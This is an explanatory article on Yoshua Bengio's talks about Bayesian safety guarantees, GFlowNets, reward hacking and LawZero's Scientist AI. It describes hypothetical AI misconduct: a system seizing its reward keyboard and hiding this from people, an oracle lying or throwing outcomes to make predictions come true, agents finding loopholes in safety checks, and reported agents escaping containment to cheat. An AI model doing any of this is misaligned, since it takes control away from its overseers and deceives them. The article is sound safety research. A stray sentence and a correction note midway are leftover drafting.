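# Yoshua Bengio's technical talks on quantitative AI safety guarantees, 2023–2024

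## The talks and the idea they presented

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Between November 2023 and November 2024 he gave a series of talks on how to build an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee, which is an upper limit on the probability that the system will do serious harm. He spoke to machine learning researchers, mathematicians and people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

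Bengio's proposal is roughly that an AI should consider many explanations of the data it has seen instead of settling on one, weight each by how well supported it is, and use all of them to estimate the probability that a proposed action does harm. If that probability is above a threshold, the AI does not take the action. Bengio offered this as a direction for research. He described what his group had built by December 2023 as "fairly small-scale" compared with a full model of the world (Bengio, 2023). He said this in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, a keynote in New Orleans whose transcript is the fullest record of the series.

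### A robot in front of two doors

In the keynote, Bengio explained the idea with a toy example. A robot stands in front of two doors and can go left or right. Two theories, A and B, are compatible with everything it has seen so far. A theory here is a candidate explanation of how the world works that assigns probabilities to data and outcomes.

| | Robot goes left | Robot goes right |
|---|---|---|
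| If theory A is true | People die | Robot gets cake |
| If theory B is true | Robot gets cake | Neutral |

The two theories are equally likely. Suppose the robot learned only one of them in training, and chance determined which. A robot with theory A goes right, and nobody dies whichever theory is true. A robot with theory B goes left for the cake, and people die if theory A is true. The robot holds B with probability 1/2, and A is true with probability 1/2. These two events are independent because the data favour neither theory, so the probability of deaths is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%.

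A robot that keeps both theories calculates that going left has a one-half chance of killing people. Going right kills nobody under either theory and has a one-half chance of leading to cake. The robot goes right, because the worst outcome there is getting no cake.

Training a neural network to hold a single theory is close to standard practice. Maximum likelihood training adjusts a network until the observed data are as probable as possible under it, and the result is one network, which amounts to one theory. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it collects more reward, has the same effect. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a February 2024 blog post that works out the keynote's argument more carefully, Bengio explained that nothing in these training objectives requires the network to keep track of the other plausible theories. The network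 can then be confidently wrong. Bengio told the New Orleans audience that this can be funny in a chatbot but could be extremely dangerous in a system that picks actions.

To decide how much weight each theory deserves, Bengio used Bayes' rule. With θ for a theory and D for the data, it reads:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × P(D | θ)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability of the theory before the AI has any data. P(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. Their product is proportional to the posterior, P(θ | D), which is the probability of the theory given the data. Dividing each product by the sum of the products over all theories gives the posterior probabilities. In New Orleans, Bengio defined θ broadly, to include both general statements about the world and a specific explanation of every data point.

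Bengio suggested a version of Occam's razor for the prior. A theory that takes L bits to write in a formal language, such as a programming language, has a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the prior. He put no limit on the length, so that the set of theories includes the correct one, or at least the best one a human could come up with.

Suppose, in the two-door example, that theory B is one bit shorter than theory A and both fit the data equally well. B then has twice the prior of A and the same likelihood, so the posteriors are two thirds for B and one third for A. A robot that adopts only the more probable theory, B, goes left and kills people with probability one third. Picking the best-supported theory therefore does not solve the problem. If the robot keeps both theories, it still finds a one-in-three chance of deaths behind the left door and goes right.

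The threshold applies to the probability of harm averaged over the theories. In the original example, the estimated probability is 50% for the left door and zero for the right, so any sensible threshold blocks the left door. Bengio admitted that the choice is easy with two theories, and said he wanted to think about how to keep track of an exponentially large number of them. The example is also easy because one door is harmless under both theories. With very many theories, almost any action will look harmful under some of them, so a rule that demanded zero risk would keep the robot from ever choosing a door. The threshold therefore has to be above zero, but the example doesn't show how high to set it.

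### Why more data may not settle the matter

The robot might not be able to identify the right theory even if it watched the doors for longer. Bengio noted that the set of theories compatible with the data tends to shrink exponentially as data come in, but he also drew on a result from the theory of causality that even infinite observational data can be compatible with several causal theories.

A causal theory specifies which variables directly cause which others. If two quantities rise and fall together in a long record, the first may drive the second, or the second may drive the first. A theory of either kind can reproduce any pattern in the record exactly, so more observations of the same sort would not distinguish them, however many were added. An intervention could distinguish them, if someone set the first quantity by hand and checked whether the second moved. Researchers call the set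 of causal graphs compatible with the same distribution of observations a Markov equivalence class.

Experiments can shrink such a class, so the ambiguity is not always permanent. But some experiments are impossible. As Bengio put it, we cannot intervene on the sun. Others are too dangerous, such as trying an action to find out whether it is catastrophic. The problem is also more serious for an AI that acts than for one that only forecasts, because an action is itself an intervention. Two theories can agree about every past observation and still disagree about what will happen if the AI does something new, which a safety check must predict.

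This seems to me-independent of any view about how AI will develop.

 (Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted.)

### The talks and their audiences

Bengio presented this idea to quite different audiences and changed what he put first depending on the audience. The earliest talk was a webinar for two Harvard groups, the AI Safety Student Team and the Machine Learning Foundations Group. Its title described safety that improves with more compute "rather than the other way around", a reference to the worry that an AI trained to maximize reward becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, reported his remarks on democracy, regulation and open-source software but almost none of the technical content, so the title is the best guide to his argument there.

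About three weeks later, he gave a public lecture to the Canadian Mathematical Society, *Mathematical challenges towards safe AI*. In the abstract (Bengio, 2023), he repeated the claim about compute but stressed that nobody yet knows how to design AI systems that are provably safe and controllable. He also compared the AI he had in mind to scientists and mathematicians, who look for theories compatible with reason and evidence.

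In New Orleans, Bengio presented equations, explained GFlowNets, the neural networks he hoped to use to sample theories, and ended with a list of unsolved problems. Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, counted 149 participants, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, academics and government officials. The workshop was the second in a series run by the research organisation FAR.AI, and apparently the only one at which Bengio spoke in these two years. He does not appear in the session lists of the *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* (2023), the *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024) or the *Bay Area Alignment Workshop* (2024). His April 2024 talk, *How Could We Design Aligned & Provably Safe AI?*, was part of FAR.AI's weekly seminar in Berkeley (*FAR Seminar*, 2024).

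In Vienna, Bengio spoke to a full lecture hall at an anniversary of the computer science faculty. The abstract, in the University of Vienna's *Talk by Yoshua Bengio "Obtaining Safety Guarantees to avoid AI Catastrophic Risks"* (2024), begins with catastrophic scenarios and governance, then turns to "a machine learning research program". The program aims at "quantitative and conservative risk evaluations", a more modest phrase than the "Safety Guarantees" in the title.

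Two other lectures were mostly about risk. In *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects*, his slides for a European machine learning conference in Helsinki, Bengio (2024) covered the technical program in a couple of lines on "safe-by-design" AI, with hard proofs where possible and probabilistic guarantees elsewhere. He used the last slide to recruit research scientists and engineers. At Korea University, he warned that AI systems might acquire an instinct for self-preservation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI 4 Great Kings' Professor Bengio*.

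The November 2024 talk was again for specialists, in an online seminar series on AI with quantitative safety guarantees. The description that Lummis (2024) circulated in *GSAI Seminar November 2024* consists entirely of questions, most of them about what could go wrong, such as what happens if the true theory is in a small minority among the plausible ones. The event page for *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds* lists 98 attendees, and a later post with the same title (2026) links to a recording.

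| Date | Audience | Title | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2023 | Harvard student and faculty groups (webinar) | Towards AI Safety that Improves with More Compute (rather than the other way around) | Newspaper report |
| Between 1 and 4 December 2023 | Canadian Mathematical Society, Montreal | Mathematical challenges towards safe AI | Abstract |
| 10 December 2023 | Alignment Workshop, New Orleans | Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment | Transcript |
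| 16 April 2024 | FAR Seminar, Berkeley | How Could We Design Aligned & Provably Safe AI? | Recording, no transcript |
| 7 May 2024 | University of Vienna | Obtaining Safety Guarantees to avoid AI Catastrophic Risks | Abstract and video stream |
| 28 June 2024 | ELISE–ELLIS conference, Helsinki (by video) | Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects | Slides |
| 5 November 2024 | Korea University | The Era of Superintelligence | Press report |
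| 14 November 2024 | Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars (online) | Bayesian oracles and safety bounds | Description and recording |

The talks go from a promise in the first title to a page of doubts in the last description, but this difference probably has more to do with their audiences than their dates. There is little evidence that Bengio lost confidence. Titles and abstracts are written to attract an audience, and he had already raised the problem of the lone correct theory in New Orleans.

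### The governance half of the argument

Bengio planned to give about a third of the New Orleans keynote to governance. He argued that avoiding catastrophe requires solving both alignment and coordination, because people could use a perfectly obedient AI to destroy democracy. He also mentioned what he called the Frankenstein scenario, in which some people build a dangerous AI on purpose because they value intelligence above humanity.

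Bengio said he supported open-source AI, but with a reservation. Once developers release a system openly, they cannot patch it or take it back, even if someone later finds a dangerous use for it. He wanted a democratic process, rather than the head of a company, to decide on such releases.

His main institutional proposal was a network of frontier AI laboratories spread over several democratic countries. The network was meant to avoid what he called the single point of failure. If one organisation in one country builds the most powerful AI, one corrupt leader or one technical mistake is enough for disaster. But if everybody has such an AI, nobody can govern its use. He therefore wanted a limited number of laboratories, funded mostly by governments, that would share their work with each other but withhold some of it from the rest of the world. If one laboratory failed, the others would have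 systems of comparable strength.

An audience member asked who would decide which laboratories may develop frontier AI, and Bengio answered, "Democracy." When pressed on what that meant, he said that democracies have various ways of making collective decisions and that the governance of the laboratories must keep commercial interests from interfering. He did not name a body that would make the decision or give criteria for choosing the laboratories.

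Another participant asked how to bring in countries that do not value democracy. Bengio described an arrangement in which democracies would cooperate closely and share a good deal of information, while a wider group, including China and Russia, would agree only to mutual oversight, somewhat as with nuclear weapons. Independent actors such as the United Nations would check that nobody was building AI as an offensive weapon. He expected this to work only imperfectly and thought that countries would prepare countermeasures anyway. A third questioner asked whether the scheme could avoid starting from democracy at all, since much of the world's population does not live under it. Bengio invited the questioner to email him a concrete proposal and moved on.

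Bengio had recommended to the US Congress that governments prepare countermeasures against dangerous AIs that regulation and treaties fail to prevent. He thought this defense would require powerful AIs, which could themselves turn against the people who built them. He therefore wanted enough progress on alignment to come first.

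## Why Bengio wanted an AI that explains data instead of maximizing reward

Bengio's worry that a defensive AI could turn on its builders came largely from how developers train such systems. In a May 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he recalled a meeting about three years earlier where he showed reinforcement learning researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil."

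### Why a better optimizer can be more dangerous

A developer who uses reinforcement learning has to express what people want as a reward, a number that scores the system's behaviour. That score is at best an approximation. In New Orleans, Bengio drew the intended reward as a green curve and the estimated reward as a red one. The two look close at randomly chosen points. But a system that searches for the highest point on the red curve may end up at one that Bengio described as "essentially too good to be true", where the estimated reward is far above the intended one.

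As a made-up example, suppose the estimated reward is far too high for one plan in 10,000 and accurate for the rest. Someone who checks 100 random plans has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. An AI that compares ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of including an overestimated one. An AI that compares 100,000 plans will almost certainly include one, and it will choose that plan because the plan has the highest estimated reward. Both AIs have the same reward function, and the more capable one is more dangerous only because it compares more plans.

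This conclusion assumes that the errors in the reward estimate stay the same while the search improves. If extra compute also made the estimate more accurate, the danger could fall. Bengio aims to achieve this in his own proposal by using compute to improve estimates of harm.

Bengio based his main example on *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, by Michael Cohen and coauthors. In the example, people reward an AI by pressing a key that gives it plus one. If the AI understands the reward as the key press itself, it might take over the keyboard and give itself as many plus ones as it can. It then has a reason to hide what it did and to stop anyone from taking the keyboard back, because it would lose reward if it were discovered or lost control of the keyboard. Bengio called this "a kind of cartoon scenario", but he thought it captured how a conflict with humans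 could begin.

This ambiguity resembles the one in the two-door example. During training, the key goes down only when people approve, so the theory that reward follows approval and the theory that reward follows the key fit the data equally well. Their predictions differ only once the AI can reach the key.

### Would an AI that learns human wants take the keyboard?

Bengio thought the right response to the gap between the curves was to keep a distribution over plausible reward functions instead of choosing one. He credited this idea to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI stays uncertain about what humans want and learns it from their behaviour.

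An audience member whom Bengio addressed as "Anca" objected that the keyboard story does not work for CIRL, because a CIRL system would treat a key press as evidence about what the person currently wants. Taking control of the keyboard would destroy its only source of evidence, so the system would have no incentive to do it. Bengio replied that Cohen had an argument that even a Bayesian system could choose the wrong theory. He did not give the argument, and Cohen was not there to explain it.

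Anca's point seems right for CIRL as designed, because the system is built to assume that key presses reflect what humans want and has no theory in which the key itself is what matters. Bengio's reply has force if this built-in account of human behaviour is wrong. People may press the key because the AI has flattered or misled them, and a system without a theory that allows for this will misinterpret every such press. But the reply also applies to Bengio's own proposal, since it is Bayesian too. He would have to show that a wide enough set of theories, with a check on harm, protects against the same mistake.

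Another participant later asked him why his proposal would resist reward hacking better than CIRL. Bengio said that CIRL was going in the right direction but that he was not comfortable with modelling a reward function. He wanted the AI to model the causes of what people say, including their psychology, their feelings and the norms of their society. He pointed out that there are many people, so it is unclear whose reward function the AI should learn. A causal model should also generalize better from one person or society to another.

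This answer is mostly about generalization, but it bears on reward hacking in one respect. A model of why people approve of things can represent the case where they approve because someone deceived them, while a reward function fitted to their approval would count that case as a success. Bengio said his idea was inspired by the CIRL paper and a book by Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind CIRL, and he did not present it as a rival to CIRL. He said his own question was mostly how to do the inference efficiently.

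### Do trained systems pursue reward at all?

The keyboard example assumes that reinforcement learning produces a system whose goal is to get reward. When an audience member asked how likely that was, Bengio answered, "Right now, I would say not." He added that he did not know about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project then in the news, or what would come in the next few years.

The questioner was not satisfied. Cohen's results assume a policy (the rule by which a system picks its actions) that already maximizes a sum of future rewards. The questioner said the theorems do not apply without that assumption. Bengio answered that having something to maximize was the whole point of maximizing. The questioner said reinforcement learning does not do that. Bengio said he did not understand and suggested they continue in private.

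The questioner was very probably the alignment researcher Alex Turner. In a comment under his own essay, Turner wrote that he had questioned Bengio at an alignment workshop and that Bengio "was incredulous" and still disagreed after reading the essay. Turner does not name the workshop, but his account matches the transcript, including the citation of Cohen.

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and that the network need not end up valuing it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the trash going in, which are probably about trash. Later the AI may become clever enough to understand the button, but training has never strengthened the pursuit of button presses, so the AI has no particular reason to seize it. Turner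 conceded that some humans care about reward for its own sake and that AIs might come to care about it weakly. He also limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a learned model of the environment.

Turner argued that training selects equally for anything that goes along with reward, in answer to the usual objection that selecting for high reward should produce reward seekers. If a system gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people do not generally try to maximize theirs.

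Under Turner's comment, a user called Lauren suggested that the two men had meant different things. Bengio might have meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward, and Turner might have meant that the resulting policy need not pursue reward. Turner replied that he was fairly sure Bengio had been talking about the trained policies, including how they behave in situations unlike their training. He also wrote that Bengio had later seemed to back down, but in a way that did not fit Bengio's slides.

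The transcript partly supports each of them. Bengio said that present methods probably do not produce reward maximizers, which is hard to reconcile with Turner's description of his claim as strong and confident. But Lauren's reading does not solve the problem with the keyboard example, because an AI that first takes the keyboard after training must value key presses for their own sake, or at least behave as if it did. The argument about the two curves does not need that assumption. Training searches for behaviour that scores well, so it can reinforce behaviour that exploits a flaw in the score, whatever the network ends up valuing.

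Charlie Steiner, another commenter, proposed a way to test the disagreement. An agent in a simple grid world does an easy task near its starting point, and a panel of buttons elsewhere determines the actual reward. Steiner predicted that an agent trained by plain gradient descent would almost never learn to tamper with the buttons if random presses usually gave bad rewards, but that a sizeable fraction of agents that plan with a learned model of their environment would. If that is right, Turner's argument weakens as agents get better at exploring and planning.

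In his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio made a version of the claim that is closer to Turner's. He wrote that training uses rewards only to adjust the network, and that the system afterwards "keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming". He still linked the claim to capability, since a larger model trained for longer searches better for actions that achieve its goals. He was responding to incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. These incidents are good evidence that capable agents exploit the gap between a task and its score, but not that they value reward itself, because an agent trying only to complete the task as measured might do the same.

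### Scientist, oracle and agent

In New Orleans, Bengio proposed building an AI that is not an agent, which he called a simple but incomplete solution. This "pure scientist" would only come up with good theories to explain existing data. He compared it to a theoretical physicist who runs no experiments and isn't much help with everyday questions. An oracle, by contrast, answers any question, and an agent acts in the world to achieve goals.

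A pure scientist AI could help human researchers with biology or climate change, but Bengio thought it insufficient because defence against hostile AIs would probably take "an AI that is an agent and can fight the bad guys live". The system he described in the rest of the talk does more than a pure scientist. It has to estimate the probability that a proposed action does harm, so it is an oracle for at least one kind of question.

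Bengio explained in the 80,000 Hours interview that oracles have their own safety problem. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that developers would train an oracle by rewarding it for good predictions. But an oracle that optimizes for the accuracy of its future predictions has an incentive to interfere with the world. It could lie now so that people give it more compute later, or it could make the world easier to predict, for instance by getting everyone killed. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the team's results correctly. The player can predict a loss and then throw the game.

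This is the keyboard problem again, with accuracy as the reward. Bengio proposes avoiding it by training the AI only on how well it explains existing data. Its answers can't change those data, so training never favours an answer for its effect on the world.

### Scientist AI and LawZero

By 2025, Bengio was calling his design Scientist AI. In his April talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compared current AI training to the training of an actor. Developers first teach a model to imitate people and then to please them. He wanted to train something more like a psychologist, who tries to explain what people do without copying it. If a job applicant says "I agree with you", the AI should record only that the applicant said so, and weigh whether the applicant really agrees or just wants the job.

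He also announced a new nonprofit to build the system, LawZero, which he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divided agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world), each of which comes in degrees. LawZero wants its system to have as much intelligence as possible and little of the other two.

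Bengio's first proposed use for a Scientist AI was to check the actions of untrusted agents. He and his coauthors accepted in their 2025 paper on Scientist AI that the checking system must be as intelligent as the agent it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the awkward question of why anyone would use the untrusted agent if a trustworthy system of equal intelligence exists at a similar cost.

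One objection to Bengio's proposal is that companies will build agents whatever anyone recommends. When someone in the April audience asked how to convince the leading laboratories not to, Bengio said, "We're not going to be able to do that." A safe agent would be a better answer, and he was already thinking about how to get one from a Scientist AI. He said that people can ask an oracle how to achieve a goal and then decide when it becomes an agent, but admitted that he did not have all the answers.

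An audience member at another FAR.AI event that November asked whether an AI that predicts agents well is not itself capable of agency. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) more or less agreed that it is, but his concern was agency that nobody had asked for. He said users avoid this if they ask only whether statements are true, but must again deal with problems such as harmful subgoals if they ask what an agent would do to reach a goal.

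### The 2026 claim about agents

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio also said that the mathematics behind a safe predictor could be reused to build an agent with "the same kind of guarantees". The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and it would choose an action based on those estimates.

The main paper behind this claim, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, is about the predictor only. Cohen is one of the coauthors. The paper's central condition is "consequence-invariance", which means that nothing in training may reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The main theorem bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor Q at any step t:

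P(Q is dangerous at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind a safety check, would raise the risk of a specified serious harm above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by how well they meet the training objective. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when predictors are drawn at random, as they are at the start of training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

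In his November 2025 talk, Bengio had explained why R_shell should be tiny, using an example from the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent and a game takes about 100 moves, a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A predictor that steered humanity towards disaster would likewise have to give many wrong answers that all fit together.

But Go programs do beat good opponents, because their training rewards winning, which makes winning strategies vastly more common than they would be among random strategies. So the bound is only as strong as the argument that C_bad is small. Bengio and colleagues compare a hard-to-reach harmful outcome to a needle in a haystack. They argue that a system can reliably find such an outcome only if it gets a signal of how close it is, and that consequence-invariant training gives no such signal. This argument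 about how training behaves is plausible, but nobody has measured C_bad for a real system.

C_bad could also be large without any reward for harm. The post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, which is not about LawZero's design, argues that the best predictor of complicated data may be a goal-seeking one, because goal-directed reasoning is so general. A commenter objected that developers normally make predictors by fitting past observations, not by putting an agent in a box and asking it to predict. Bengio and colleagues do not rule out a hidden optimizer inside the network, but they argue that to do serious harm it would have to show up in the explanations the system writes or distort many safety estimates in a coordinated way, which the training objective penalizes.

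Outside responses so far mostly build on the design. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) addresses self-fulfilling predictions. If voters trust the AI enough, for example, it could correctly forecast either candidate as the winner of an election. In LawZero's design, the ordinary program code around the predictor, called the scaffold, chooses between such answers, and the paper works on a way to remove that choice. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent checks.

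Turning the predictor into an agent is harder than it sounds in the interview. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their paper's scope both the safety of agents built on the predictor and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. Setting such mistakes aside may be reasonable for a predictor that only answers questions, since the mistakes are scattered and do not add up to a plan. But even with an honest predictor, an agent that compares thousands of actions and takes the one with the best predicted outcome will tend to pick actions whose risks the predictor has underestimated. This is the problem of the red and green curves from New Orleans.

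Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained separately from its safety check could learn to find loopholes in it, much as people find jailbreaks, and that the check was "hopeless" against a fully adversarial agent. He would therefore train one network both to act and to check safety, so that developers could keep the agent from optimizing hard where the check is unreliable. The system would also estimate how far to trust its own answers and reject actions when it was unsure. LawZero has apparently not published a proof that this works. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's July statement accompanying the predictor paper, describes agentic extensions as still being researched.

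## How a neural network could keep track of many theories

LawZero's predictor is useful only if its probabilities are close to the posterior. The main technical subject of the New Orleans keynote was how to get such probabilities from a neural network. The robot in front of the two doors could list both of its theories, but a system that models the world has far too many to list.

### Two computations that are too big

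Bengio split the problem in two. The system has to sample theories from the posterior, so that a theory with a posterior probability of 20% comes up in about a fifth of the draws. It also has to answer questions by averaging over theories, which statisticians call marginalization:

P(answer | question, D) = Σ P(answer | question, θ) × P(θ | D)

The sum runs over every theory θ. For any one theory, a computer can get the prior from the theory's length and the likelihood by going through the data, and the theory itself implies an answer to the question. But the number of theories makes the full sum difficult. Causal graphs, for example, show a causal theory as arrows from causes to effects. If the arrows never form a loop, there are 25 possible graphs on three variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years to score all the ten-variable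 graphs.

Comparing two given theories is easy, because the sum over all theories cancels when one posterior is divided by the other. But the comparison doesn't help find the other good theories.

### Random walks and the missing fourth mode

Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard way to sample in this situation, relies on such comparisons. The computer starts with one theory and proposes a small random change. If the new theory is more probable, the computer moves to it. If the new theory is half as probable, the computer moves to it half the time. Over a long enough run, this random walk visits each theory in proportion to its posterior probability.

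The walk may have to run for a very long time, because good theories tend to come in clusters, called modes, with poor theories in between. If every route from one mode to another passes through theories a million times less probable, the walk will hardly ever cross. It stays near the mode where it began, and nothing in the samples shows that other modes are missing. Bengio called this the mixing problem.

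He then showed a picture with modes at three corners of a grid and a question mark at the fourth. A random walk doesn't use this pattern, but a neural network trained on the three known modes could predict another at the empty corner. The prediction doesn't have to be reliable, because the computer can check it by scoring the theory there. If one prediction in ten is right, thirty predictions will find a missing mode about 96% of the time.

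The gain grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose that theories differ on 20 independent yes-or-no questions and every combination of answers explains the data well. That gives about a million modes, but a network could learn the pattern from far fewer. Whether real theories follow such a regular pattern is an empirical question. Bengio acknowledged that if the modes had no structure, a network would do no better than Markov chain Monte Carlo.

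Bengio called the general approach amortized inference. An amortized method does most of its computing in advance, by training a network that then produces a sample in one quick pass, whereas Markov chain Monte Carlo does its computing when someone asks a question.

### The GFlowNet condition

The networks that Bengio's group had been developing for this purpose are generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. Write R(x,y) for the score of theory y in context x, S(x) for the total score of all theories, and π(y|x) for the probability that the network generates y. The network should generate theories in proportion to their scores, so π(y|x) should equal R(x,y)/S(x). Nobody can add up S(x) directly. Bengio moved it to the other side:

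π(y|x) × S(x) = R(x,y)

The network estimates both the sampling probabilities π and the total score S(x). Suppose that, for every theory, its estimate of S(x) times its estimate of π equals the theory's score. Adding these equations together gives the estimate of S(x) on the left, because the probabilities sum to one, and the true total score on the right. The estimate of S(x) is therefore correct, and so is the estimate of π. If the score is prior times likelihood, π is the posterior.

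Training pushes the network towards this condition by minimizing the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

Loss = (log π(y|x) + log S(x) − log R(x,y))²

An audience member asked where the score comes from, since it is proportional to the true posterior, which the network is supposed to find. Bengio answered that a computer can calculate the prior times the likelihood for any given theory without an exponential sum. The calculation is long because the likelihood covers the whole dataset, but the log of the likelihood is a sum over data points, so a small random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it, as in ordinary neural network training. He told another questioner that the prior has to be explicit because the system must compute it.

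Suppose there are only three theories, with scores of 1, 3 and 6. The solution is S = 10, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. But a network that never tries the theory with a score of 6 can settle on a different answer.

| Score of theory | Probability when S = 10 | Probability when S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the last column, 0.25 × 4 = 1 and 0.75 × 4 = 3, so the loss is zero on both theories the network tries. The training error doesn't show that the network has missed the best of the three theories.

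If the network instead gave the missing theory a probability of 0.001, sampling it once would produce a loss of about 53 (with natural logarithms), which would push the network strongly in the right direction. But a network that trains only on its own samples would draw that theory about once in a thousand tries. Bengio's remedy was to train on theories drawn from a more exploratory distribution. The mathematics allows any distribution that gives every theory some chance of being drawn.

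In the simple version, his group raised the sampler's temperature, which flattens its probabilities. At a temperature of 4, the sampler replaces each probability with its fourth root and rescales the results, so the neglected theory comes up in about one try in ten. This helps much less if the network has given the theory a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, since the fourth root of that is still 10⁻¹⁰. Sendera, Kim and colleagues therefore added a local search around good samples and a buffer that stores what the search finds, in *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024). This improved the samples on various test distributions.

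### Building a theory one step at a time

A causal graph is hard to generate in one pass, so a GFlowNet builds it one arrow at a time and ends with a special "done" action. In a tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) compared this to building a boat from Lego bricks. Adding the bricks in many different orders can produce the same boat, and this complicates the condition. A graph with three arrows can be built in six orders. If the network treated each order as a separate object with the full score, it would generate such a graph six times too often.

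Bengio skipped this part of the mathematics in New Orleans, but Sendera and colleagues write it out. For a sequence of steps τ that ends in object x, the condition becomes:

Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x)

Z is the total score, P_F(τ) is the probability that the network takes those steps, and P_B(τ | x) is the share of the object's score assigned to that way of building it. If the score is divided equally, each of the six orders gets a sixth of the graph's score, and the graph as a whole gets the right probability.

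Bengio's group published its first paper on sampling causal graphs this way in 2022, and that version generated only the graph. By the time of the keynote, the group was also starting to sample the numerical parameters, which describe how strongly each cause acts. The experiments were small, so they support the method for small scientific models more than for a model of the world.

One participant asked how anyone would use a GFlowNet trained to produce theories of everything. Bengio said he didn't want it to generate one huge theory, because the system would go too long without feedback. Human scientists write papers that each cover a few aspects of the world and are self-contained enough to test against experiments. A GFlowNet could likewise generate small pieces of theory. This makes training more practical, but two pieces can each explain their own data well and still contradict each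 other. Bengio did not explain in the talk how the system would detect such contradictions.

### From sampled theories to answers

The participant had meant to ask what happens once the sampler exists, since nobody can average over exponentially many sampled theories. Bengio proposed training another network, the marginalizer, to answer questions directly.

The marginalizer can learn from one theory at a time. The computer draws a theory from the sampler, works out what that theory predicts, and trains the marginalizer to match the prediction. In the example with scores of 1, 3 and 6, suppose that only the theory with a score of 6 predicts harm. The prediction is then "harm" in 60% of the training cases. If the loss is the squared error, the best single answer is 0.6, which is the posterior probability of harm. At run time the network gives this number without drawing any theories. If the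 sampler had drawn only S = 4, the marginalizer would have learned a probability of zero.

Bengio preferred this to averaging over a batch of samples because a batch may cover only 1% of the modes. A network might learn the pattern behind the modes and give the right average without covering them all. Another audience member said prior-fitted networks already do this, and Bengio agreed the idea was the same. These networks train on many artificial datasets drawn from a prior and learn to make Bayesian predictions for a new dataset directly. They need no separate sampler for the posterior, but their training data must resemble the real problem, which is hard to arrange when the problem covers the whole world.

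### What more compute can improve

Bengio's claim that safety would improve with compute depends on this training scheme. If the loss reaches zero everywhere, the network samples from the exact posterior. More compute allows a bigger network and more training, which should bring the loss closer to zero. Bengio, Malkin and Jain point out that a GFlowNet can query its score as often as the developers' compute allows, so it has no fixed set of training examples to memorize. They consider underfitting "the real danger", and more compute usually reduces it.

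The claim holds only if the network is large enough to represent the posterior, training gets close to the best possible solution, and exploration reaches the important modes. A low average loss is weak evidence of success if the average leaves those modes out. The exploration requirement is probably the hardest to meet, because nobody has a list of the modes to check against, and using extra compute to retrain on familiar theories will not find new ones.

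Even if all this holds, more compute only brings the estimate closer to the posterior, without bringing the posterior closer to the truth. The robot at the two doors would still give each theory a probability of one half after unlimited computation, because its data do not favour either. In their 2026 paper on the predictor, Bengio and colleagues describe the posterior as a target that training approaches "with more compute, not more data", and leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognize a given hazard. Their accuracy results also hold only in the limit, and do not establish how much compute is enough.

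### Doubts about amortization

A researcher from MIT who worked on probabilistic programming, which uses computer programs as statistical models, told Bengio that some people at MIT did not expect amortized inference to work. Their concern was that a network learns to approximate the posterior for the kinds of observations it was trained on, but may suddenly face a different kind in the real world. For example, a network that infers the layout of a scene from images may have to infer it from sounds.

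Bengio replied that this is just generalization, which neural networks do better than any other method. The network would need sounds in its training data, but large models already handle several kinds of input. He expected a system that learns causes to cope better with unfamiliar situations, and said that a Bayesian system would answer "I don't know" when it didn't know enough, which he called the real core of the talk.

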